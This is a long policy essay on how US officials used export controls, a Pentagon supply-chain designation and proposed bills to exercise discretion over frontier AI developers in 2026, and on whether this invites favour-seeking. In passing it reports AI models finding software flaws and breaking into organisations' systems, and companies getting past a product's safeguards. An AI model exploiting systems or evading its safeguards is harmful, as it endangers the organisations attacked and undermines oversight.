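The government can make a strong case for what it did in June. According to public reports, the models had found unknown software flaws and written code to exploit them, and several companies had reportedly got past the safeguards on a product that anyone could use. A public rule would have taken months and might have drawn attention to the weakness, whereas an is-informed letter took effect the same day. Officials then gave organisations that defend critical infrastructure access to Mythos first, tested the repair and lifted the controls within three weeks. In July it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, so worries about AI and hacking had a real basis. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another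 administration might have done the same.

Critics on the left and right share many objections to the administration's approach. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based". The conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress both signed a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking the White House to publish the framework. The signatories also worried that rules known only to the largest companies would help those companies capture the regulator.

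The critics' best argument is that officials held one company to a standard that every company would fail. This rests on Anthropic's claims that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that a rule against every narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. Officials acted against the company without published criteria or review by other departments, and settled the terms of its return in private. The company had been in a dispute with another part of the government since February.

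An emergency can justify a private letter sent on a Friday evening, but it is a much weaker excuse for an unpublished framework in October. By then the repair had been in place for more than three months, and officials could have released the criteria without the test questions. The critics' complaint about secrecy is therefore well supported. Their suggestion of political retaliation is less well supported, because OpenAI was also delayed and Fable came back with a repair that government testers had checked.

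### How the record fits the four conditions

The first condition, that most firms are in breach, hardly matters where a company needs permission. If Anthropic is right about jailbreaks, the condition is met anyway, because every developer has a model with some weakness in its safeguards.

The record meets the second condition. Lutnick's letters are good evidence that he decided which company to write to, which organisations could use Mythos and when the controls would end. Kessler's testimony confirms that Commerce did not need other departments to agree.

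The penalty was also large. A developer that earns $60 billion a year, a third of it from one model, would lose nearly $1 billion in sales if it lost that model for 18 days. That is about a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation under California's SB 53. If S in the worked example rises to $1 billion and v is 1, the best amount to spend on favour is about $30 million. Bove adds another cost, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would not like a company whose main product the government could switch off.

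There is much less evidence for the fourth condition, that favour changes how officials behave. Some of it concerns what the companies believe. Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown and its policy chief Sarah Heck to lead the talks, rather than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had clashed with the administration. The Miami Herald describes this as a deliberate attempt to reduce friction, though a company may send tactful negotiators to any regulator.

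The companies' silence is a more telling sign. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) summarises Politico interviews in which industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers because they feared this might lead to export controls. An unnamed adviser to leading developers felt that the companies were "walking on eggshells". This resembles the caution that Stern and Hassid found among Chinese lawyers and journalists, and it suggests that Anthropic's case changed how other companies behaved. But a few anonymous remarks cannot show how widespread the fear was, or that a more outspoken company would have suffered for speaking up.

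The chip deals come closer to meeting the fourth condition, because permission followed a concession unrelated to security. But they do not show that officials preferred one firm to another.

### Old powers in place of an AI statute

Very little of this leverage came from AI safety laws. The export statute dates from 2018 and the law behind the chip tariff from 1962. Agencies could favour cooperative suppliers under ordinary purchasing rules. The executive order created a review but no penalty, and ten days later Commerce used its existing powers to add one. Missouri's attorney general had similarly used a consumer protection law a year earlier.

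American developers already had an incentive to please officials, which complicates the argument that vague AI safety rules would create one. Blocking every AI safety bill in Congress would not have removed it, and the lack of a statute may have made matters worse. The Just Security article on the June directive argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off private orders to use. In its protest of 12 June, Anthropic asked for a statute and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

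However, if Congress gave developers clear duties and a safe harbour but left the export law unchanged, a company could meet every duty and still receive an is-informed letter, as Nvidia did for a chip that complied with the published limits. The export law also did not force Commerce to act privately for long. Mayer Brown points out that the department could publish a control under an existing category for newly restricted items, with technical limits that apply to every developer.

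## How AI companies and the courts responded

If officials' discretion gives companies a reason to seek favour, we would expect AI companies to have tried harder to please officials as the government used its powers against them. Part of this prediction is easy to check because companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Donations and lawsuits provide more evidence, though some of it counts against the claim.

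### Lobbying

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

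Some of this lobbying clearly concerned Anthropic's troubles. In the first quarter, its lobbyists talked to lawmakers about supply chain risk and acceptable use policies, the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. In the second quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, they met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. Steel found that companies under investigation by the SEC reacted in the same way.

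The timing fits less well, because Anthropic's lobbying spending had already grown before the Pentagon dispute became public. The company spent $3.1 million in 2025 and averaged about $900,000 a quarter over the last three quarters, two and a half times the first-quarter level. The export control letter arrived with only 18 days of the second quarter left, so it can explain little of that quarter's increase.

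Lobbying on AI also grew among organisations that faced no such threat. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* describes AI lobbying spreading into health care, finance, energy and defence. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group with no models for an official to block, more than tripled its first-quarter lobbying spending to $420,000.

OpenAI's lobbying spending nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic's nearly tripled, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. The government had not taken comparable action against Google or Microsoft, so the difference fits the claim. But it may also reflect the fact that Google and Microsoft already had large Washington operations, while the younger companies were still building theirs.

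Nvidia and AMD fit the claim less well. Both needed licences to export to China, yet their first-quarter lobbying stayed at about the previous year's level. These figures exclude their clearest concession, the share of revenue they had agreed to give the government, because it did not count as lobbying.

Lobbying is different from favour. A lobbyist may explain to a senator how a model works, or ask for a clearer statute, which would reduce the need for favours. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Its lobbyists had worked for much of the year on children's online safety and privacy, which have little to do with controlling frontier models.

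### Donations and gifts

Donations to a politician come closer to the definition of a favour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump and can accept unlimited sums. Sam Altman gave $1 million for the January 2025 inauguration, and a start-up he had co-founded gave MAGA Inc. $5 million days before the inauguration. These figures come from *Big Tech Embraces Trump* by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, which calculates that technology companies, executives and investors spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and the Republicans.

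The total combines about $545 million of election spending from official records, $35 million for the inauguration and $73 million in other payments. More than half of it, $361 million, came from Elon Musk and his companies. About three quarters of the election money went to the 2024 campaign, before Trump had any power to enforce rules against the donors. The other payments include what Google and Meta paid to settle lawsuits, and what Amazon paid for a documentary about Melania Trump. Amazon may have had commercial reasons for buying the film, although it offered $40 million when the next-highest bid was $14 million.

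The tally is too low in some ways, because it leaves out gifts of unknown size, including those that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made towards a new White House ballroom. These gifts are better evidence of favour-seeking than lobbying is, because they involve no argument about policy. Public Citizen also describes a favour that cost almost nothing. After Trump telephoned Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, the company apparently dropped a plan to show shoppers how much tariffs had added to prices. Trump then praised Bezos for solving the problem "very quickly".

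None of this shows what the donors received in return. Many wanted policies that would help the whole industry, such as federal action against state AI laws and faster approval of data centres. That is closer to regulatory capture than to a bargain over one company's treatment. The Brockmans gave their own money and may simply support the president. Despite their donation, the government still asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, though it treated OpenAI more gently than it treated Anthropic.

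Anthropic instead gave $40 million to Public First Action, a fund that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). It gave half of this in late July, a few weeks after Commerce lifted the export controls. The administration did not want the rules the fund was campaigning for, so the donations suggest that pleasing it was not Anthropic's main concern. Critics in Congress suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hold back competitors. If they are right, the donations are an attempt at regulatory capture, which is a different problem from seeking the administration's favour.

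### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic also sued the government, after a contract dispute in which officials made an unusually open threat. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in autumn 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

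On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage military systems. He might instead declare Claude essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused in a public statement two days later.

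On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told it they were worried about the ban, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

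The Pentagon wanted fewer safeguards and used procurement law to punish an AI company for refusing. The case is good evidence about whether officials will use a legal power against an AI company that displeases them, but it is little evidence about vague safety duties, because no AI safety rule was involved.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One went to Lin in San Francisco and the other to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Calvert, 2026, *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*).

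### The arguments in court

The government's justification came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who later said export controls could keep AI companies in line. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also objected to an Anthropic executive questioning the use of Claude in an operation. Government lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware, so the military has to trust the supplier. They said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private.

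The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, since no army wants a supplier to have a say in how it uses a weapon. Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier. The lawsuits challenged punishment that went far beyond ending those purchases.

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, the instruction to contractors and one of the two designations. JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* reports that she called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

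A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

Lin found plenty of evidence about the government's motive. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and given the company top-secret clearance. Nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The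 government also produced no evidence that Anthropic could alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

Lin also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. Pentagon regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael carried it out while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He was therefore seeking a concession from the company while deciding how dangerous it was, which makes a bargain over enforcement much easier, whatever his motives.

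By contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while they considered the case, although they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in the military's choice of AI during a war.

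On 25 September the same judges voted two to one to uphold the designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims.

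The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the D.C. Circuit's decision, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority thought "manipulate" could simply mean to control a system and "deny" could mean to decline to allow something, so a supplier did not need bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied in dissent that Congress had been worried about deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

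The majority's reading reaches well beyond Anthropic. Most AI developers have usage policies, and any that are willing to enforce them against the Pentagon could now count as supply chain risks. In the worked example, this pushes v close to 1 for the Pentagon's AI suppliers, and officials can then decide which of them to exclude. A broad court ruling can therefore leave companies as exposed as a badly drafted law does.

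The full terms of OpenAI's contract, which are not public, could show whether officials treated the two companies differently for the same conduct. OpenAI says its deal includes safeguards against misuse. If the Pentagon accepted similar limits from a company that had not criticised it, Anthropic's restrictions could not explain its punishment. The difference in treatment would be much easier to defend if OpenAI gave the Pentagon everything it wanted.

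### Where the appeals stand

The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court for the western states to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal against the August ruling too. The August ruling was still in force a month later, when the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result.

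On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

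For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but cannot enforce the wider boycott. Still, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers are advising contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If a contractor decides that Claude is not worth the risk, Anthropic loses the customer without further government action.

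### The limits on selective enforcement

American law protects companies from punishment for their opinions much better than it protects the public from leniency toward companies with political connections. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, unless the statute gives the agency guidelines to follow. If officials ignored a dangerous flaw in a well-connected developer's model, a rival would therefore have little chance of forcing them to act.

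A company can argue that officials pursued it and spared others, but the Supreme Court made this very hard to prove in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Black defendants in Los Angeles claimed that prosecutors had chosen them for crack cocaine charges because of their race. They showed that the defendants were Black in all 24 such cases that the local federal defender's office had closed in 1991. The Court held that they could not even see the prosecutors' files without first identifying people of other races who could have faced the same charges but did not.

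*Armstrong* was a criminal case about race, but an AI developer alleging political bias would face a similar difficulty. It would need to find a comparable competitor with better political relations, and the government holds the documents that could settle the matter.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is the case closest to the bargain the claim describes. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who then ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would take less interest in certain widespread insurance violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not use regulatory threats or promises of leniency to suppress someone else's views. New York's AI oversight office will be part of the same department.

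The association sued, not Lloyd's. A company that accepts leniency has no reason to reveal the deal, so such a case usually depends on an injured third party finding out. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier law had not made it clear enough that her conduct was illegal. In Anthropic's case, Lin used the Supreme Court's decision to reject the argument that a contract dispute involves only business conduct and not speech.

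The rule of fair notice deals more directly with vagueness. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's rulings against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity. The broadcasters had aired the material before the commission announced that such brief material was indecent, so they could not have known it would be treated that way. A developer could use this argument if an official punished it for past conduct under a new reading of a vague duty. The argument would be weaker against a licence requirement that starts on the day a letter arrives, because the letter gives the developer notice.

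### Why Anthropic could prove retaliation

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from the officials themselves. Calvert points out that they could have ended the contract and found another supplier. Instead, Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics on social media, in the same posts that announced the punishment. By contrast, the officials in Bækken's Russian cases put nothing in writing.

A more careful official would be much harder to beat in court. In another case in 2026, an appeals court upheld one of Trump's executive orders despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. Lin distinguished that case, writing that the executive order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a genuine basis in national security. If Hegseth had sent Anthropic a short letter about technical risks and said nothing in public, Lin would have had far less evidence of retaliation, and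 even the evidence Hegseth did leave failed to persuade two judges in Washington.

A company that keeps quiet to avoid trouble also cannot use retaliation law, because officials have done nothing to it that it could challenge. The anonymous industry remarks about "walking on eggshells" suggest that some AI companies were already keeping quiet for this reason.

### Suing, settling and refusing

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court but negotiated with Commerce over the June export controls.

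| | Pentagon designation | June export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's response | Two lawsuits | Negotiation |
| First relief | After 27 days | After 14 days |
| Full relief | None yet | After 18 days |
| Commitments to the government | None | Three |
| Public ruling on the government's powers | Two, in conflict | None |

The court moved quickly once Anthropic sued. Lin issued her first order 17 days later, although her final ruling came exactly six months after Hegseth's announcement. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the announcement and the court had moved at the same speed, the first relief would have arrived about as quickly as the export controls ended.

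Anthropic still had good reasons to negotiate in June. Its newest models were off the market, so it was losing sales every day, and a judge might not act quickly. The Commerce Department had given a security reason without the political insults. The export statute also exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agencies. Anthropic won several of its claims against the Pentagon under that act. Unless a court can hear such a case within days, a company in this position may settle even if it thinks the government is acting illegally.

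Anthropic's lawsuits did not end its dealings with the government. In April, while both cases were under way, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials, which the company called productive, and several agencies were preparing to use its new Mythos model. Anthropic also provided resources to secure important software at no cost to its national security customers. Officials may have valued that as a favour, though it was also useful safety work. Two months later, Commerce imposed the first export controls of this kind on Anthropic. No public evidence shows whether the lawsuits played a part.

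Anthropic and OpenAI responded in yet another way in December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

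The NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, so both companies had a strong reason to please the agency. Their statement is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that an exposed company gives officials whatever they ask for. It does not prove that the companies defied the agency, because they did not say they had refused and may have slowed the work in private. They also acted together, which made it harder for the agency to punish one and reward the other.

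## Drafting rules that leave less to sell

Legislators can use eight drafting devices to leave a dishonest official with less to offer, though careful wording cannot make officials honest. Some help a developer know that it complies, while others limit what officials may decide, what they may ask for in return or how long a restriction lasts. Most also make it harder to deal with unforeseen dangers. The numbers in the sample clauses are invented.

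### Triggers and safe harbours

A measurable trigger attacks the first of the four conditions, that most firms are in breach or cannot show that they are not:

> A developer must report every training run of more than 10^26 operations within 14 days of starting it.

With a fixed computing-power threshold, nobody has to judge whether a model is "advanced" or "dangerous". But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If developers halved the computing power they needed every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take a quarter of that in two years and fall below a threshold set at 10^26. Somebody has to update the threshold, and whoever does so also has discretion.

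Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A hostile official therefore could not change the definition to target one company. However, Congress might leave the old definition in place for years.

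A trigger can also be based on a model's capabilities. Executive Order 14409 uses such a trigger, but officials set the threshold through a classified process. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, note that the order does not specify which factors will count or how much of the assessment officials will make public. Developers who cannot see the threshold are about as uncertain as they would be under a vague duty, even if the threshold is exact.

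A safe harbour attacks the same condition from the other side, by telling a developer when it has done enough:

> A developer whose model passes the tests in Schedule A has met its duty to mitigate risk for that model for 12 months, unless the developer concealed a danger it knew about.

The drawback is that some developers will do nothing beyond Schedule A. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties. A legislature could keep most of that backstop by protecting developers from official penalties but not from victims' lawsuits, where officials have no leniency to sell.

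### Grounds for refusal and deadlines

Where a developer needs permission, officials can hold it back without finding a breach. A closed list of grounds attacks the second condition, officials' freedom to choose whom to act against:

> The office may refuse release only if the model fails a test in Schedule A, the developer has not secured the model's weights, or the application contains a false statement.

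An official who dislikes a company then has to establish one of three facts. Because the list cannot cover every danger, drafters often want to add a final ground such as "the public interest", which would make the other three pointless. A separate emergency power with its own limits is a better way to deal with unexpected dangers.

A deadline attacks the third condition by limiting what delay can cost:

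> If the office has not refused a complete application in writing within 30 days, the developer may release the model.

Setting a deadline for officials to decide helps less than one might expect. Suppose each day of delay costs the firm in the worked example $10 million, and officials could otherwise hold its model back for 50 days. Without a deadline, the firm spends about $23 million on favour. With a 30-day deadline, it still spends about $18 million, and the spending falls to zero only if the deadline is cut to five days.

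Nobody can examine a frontier model properly in five days. Even the 30 days of access under the executive order may be tight. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. Under one proposal for compulsory government testing, developers could release a model if the testers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a check would constrain developers only to the extent that the testers have the capacity to carry it out.

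Approval by default can also bring favouritism back. If five developers each submit six models a year and the office can test only 24, six models are released untested, and officials can favour a developer by choosing not to test its models. Requiring the office to test applications in the order they arrive would remove most of that choice, though it might put a harmless model ahead of a dangerous one. Officials can also pause the approval deadline by calling an application incomplete, so the statute has to list what a complete one contains.

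### Graduated penalties

Graduated penalties attack the third condition too:

> The penalty is up to $10,000 a day for a late report, up to $1 million for a false report, and up to 2 percent of annual revenue for releasing a model that failed a test.

If penalties scale with the seriousness of the violation, a developer that files a report a week late has little reason to seek officials' favour. But a penalty small enough to discourage favour-seeking may also be too small to encourage safety work, as California's may be. The scale also has to depend on facts, because officials who can decide that a late report was a "false" one can still move a company from a trivial penalty to a serious one.

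### Unrelated conditions and named companies

Only one of the devices is aimed squarely at the fourth condition, that favour changes what officials do:

> No official may make a permission depend on a payment, a donation, a public statement, the location of an investment or anything else that does not reduce the risk named in the order. Any such condition is void.

A clause banning unrelated conditions would have covered the share of revenue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government, and perhaps OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. It would also block some useful bargains, such as a developer's offer to help hospitals repair their software while officials review its model. Enforcement is a bigger problem. The existing ban on export licence fees did not stop the chip deal, because neither company wanted to challenge the deal. The clause would do little unless somebody other than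 the licence holder could sue to enforce it. It would also do nothing about favours that nobody requests, such as a company's decision to keep quiet.

Another device is to restrict a capability and not a company:

> No developer may offer the public a model that completes more than half of the tests in Schedule B unless its safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts to misuse that ability.

This works against both the second and fourth conditions. An official who wants to hurt one developer has to hurt its equally capable rivals too, and they will object. But the clause takes longer to write than a letter, may show attackers where to look, and restricts developers whose safeguards nobody has beaten. An official could also set the threshold so that only one model crosses it.

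A compromise would let officials issue an emergency order against a single company and have the order lapse after, say, three weeks unless they had proposed a general rule by then. In June 2026 this would have let Commerce stop Fable 5, but to keep the ban in place longer, it would have had to propose a standard that also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

### Time limits, and evidence from corrupt settings

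An expiry date caps the harm that an emergency order can do, so it attacks the third condition:

> An emergency order ends after 30 days. The secretary may renew it twice, each time on evidence newer than the last order.

Each time officials renew a temporary order, they can ask the company for something in return. A company under a 30-day order that can be renewed without limit may therefore face more demands than a company under one long order. Capping renewals avoids this, but a real danger may last longer than the cap allows, and the legislature then has to act.

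There is little evidence that these drafting rules work where officials are corrupt. The closest tests are the auditors' checklist in Punjab and Russia's limits on inspections. The Russian limits helped mainly where regional government was more open. Better wording seems to work only if somebody outside the agency notices when officials ignore it.

### The case for keeping broad standards

Schuett and colleagues (2024) argued for starting with principles and adding rules later, and their case still has force. Developers can game a known test, and a closed list reflects the dangers of the year it was written. Mark and Scher favour requiring official approval for new models, and in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) they worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. But they also expect courts to consider how specific an approval scheme is, so a very broad one might not survive a lawsuit.

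Many AI safety practices have become settled since 2024. The EU's Code of Practice and China's testing standard replaced some vague wording with deadlines and pass marks, and California and New York dropped their broadest duties. Reporting, testing and the security of model weights are now familiar enough for lawmakers to write fairly exact rules about them.

Rule-makers have made much less progress on defining how safe a model must be. Even the EU's Code leaves that to the companies. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues help to explain why in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, where they argue that more concrete proposals expose more conflicts between their goals. Legislators can all vote for "adequate" safeguards, but to set a numerical limit they would have to say how many successful attacks on hospitals they would accept in return for a more useful model.

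Vague wording may therefore be unavoidable for the overall level of risk, at least for now. A legislature could still limit what officials do with it:

> Starting two years after this duty takes effect, the regulator may impose a fine only for breach of a rule it has published. It may still order a developer to correct a danger.

The regulator could still respond to a new danger but could no longer threaten a large fine based on one adjective. It would also have a reason to write the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that private auditors can never replace the government's own authority to act when those auditors fail. That is a good argument for a broad power to correct but a much weaker one for a broad power to punish.

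### Whether officials will sell any licensing power

Some critics think redrafting licensing rules won't solve the problem. Even with a closed list of requirements, officials still decide how hard to test a model and how quickly to respond to a company. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to meet published export limits, but the government then told it in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. These critics argue that officials will sell any power to grant permission, so the only reliable protection is not to give them that power.

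Guha and colleagues are also cautious about licensing, but for different reasons. They doubt that regulators can define one standard for models with so many different uses, expect licence holders to be hard to supervise, and warn that licences may protect established companies from competition. They also question whether licensing would reduce the harm. In one exercise, MIT students spent an hour with chatbots and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. If that is right, controlling laboratories and suppliers of materials might do more good than licensing chatbots.

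Guha and colleagues made this argument in late 2023, and events have since weakened parts of it. After the break-ins by AI models in 2026, the case that AI hacking is dangerous no longer depends on information a student could have found in an encyclopedia. They also wrote that no agency was well placed to audit AI systems, but the Commerce Department's testing centre has since carried out dozens of assessments. Their worry about established companies has held up better, since few companies have seen the White House's testing framework.

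Supporters of a statute reply that without one, officials will use cruder powers. Rep. Lieu's office complains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. Mark and Scher add that a lasting approval scheme would need a new act of Congress, because courts are unlikely to find such a large power in an old law.

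The reply is convincing about the United States, where the government stopped a model even though it had no AI licensing law. But the reply supports a new statute only if that statute removes the older powers. Otherwise the critics are right, because the statute gives officials one more way to pressure a developer.

### Two bills compared

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give officials power over frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.

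| Device | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable triggers | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers for revenue and spending; Commerce can only raise the thresholds | $100 million of computing power and $500 million of revenue; Homeland Security updates the definitions every year |
| Closed grounds for action | One ground for an emergency order, "imminent catastrophic risk" | Four kinds of "covered incident" |
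| Safe harbour | Only for reasonable statements made in good faith | None, but a minor breach corrected within 30 days does not count |
| Deadlines | 30 days to decide a hearing | Five days to answer a petition; silence counts as refusal |
| Maximum penalties per day | $10,000 for not registering, $1 million for most other breaches, $10 million for defying an order | $2 million for most breaches, $20 million for breaching the rules on emergency orders |
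| Ban on unrelated conditions | None, but an order must state what would end it | None, but the action must be "proportionate" |
| Orders framed by capability | No, an order names the developer and the model | No, an order goes to the company concerned |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |

The FRONTIER Act does better on most of these points. It creates no licence for models. A large developer files a statement about its ownership and contacts and pays a fee, and the bill gives Commerce no grounds for refusing the filing. The thresholds are less well designed, because Commerce could raise them but not lower them. This prevents it from lowering a threshold to catch a company it dislikes, but it could still raise one to exempt a company it favours. It also could not lower the computing threshold if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous.

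The bill is vaguest about how safe a model must be. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a private verifier. The verifier would judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to calculate this for a general-purpose model. Under the July text, developers could be fined for breaches such as denying the verifier access, but not for failing the test itself.

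But Commerce would license the verifiers, and it would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved failed the same vague test. Verifiers would therefore have reason to please Commerce, and developers would have reason to please verifiers.

The bill's reporting rules would be the easiest for a developer to break. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident involve no harm. One of them is "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

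The emergency power is also broader than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. A risk can therefore count as imminent even if the disaster itself is not close. The commerce secretary must also carry out a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only if the department has published methods for one. A secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods.

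A first order could last 45 days, and courts could not review most of its effects until a final order followed. The developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion a year in sales from one model, would lose about $2.5 billion in sales over that time. Anthropic's models returned in less than half that time. The bill does let courts hear claims that the section itself or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but a claim that officials used one order as retaliation does not fit that wording well.

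Its most relevant clause makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used any other method. The clause answers much of the objection that a new statute would only add to the government's powers, but whether it applies depends on the reason officials give. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic relied partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the models. A department that gave only that reason could argue that the clause did not apply.

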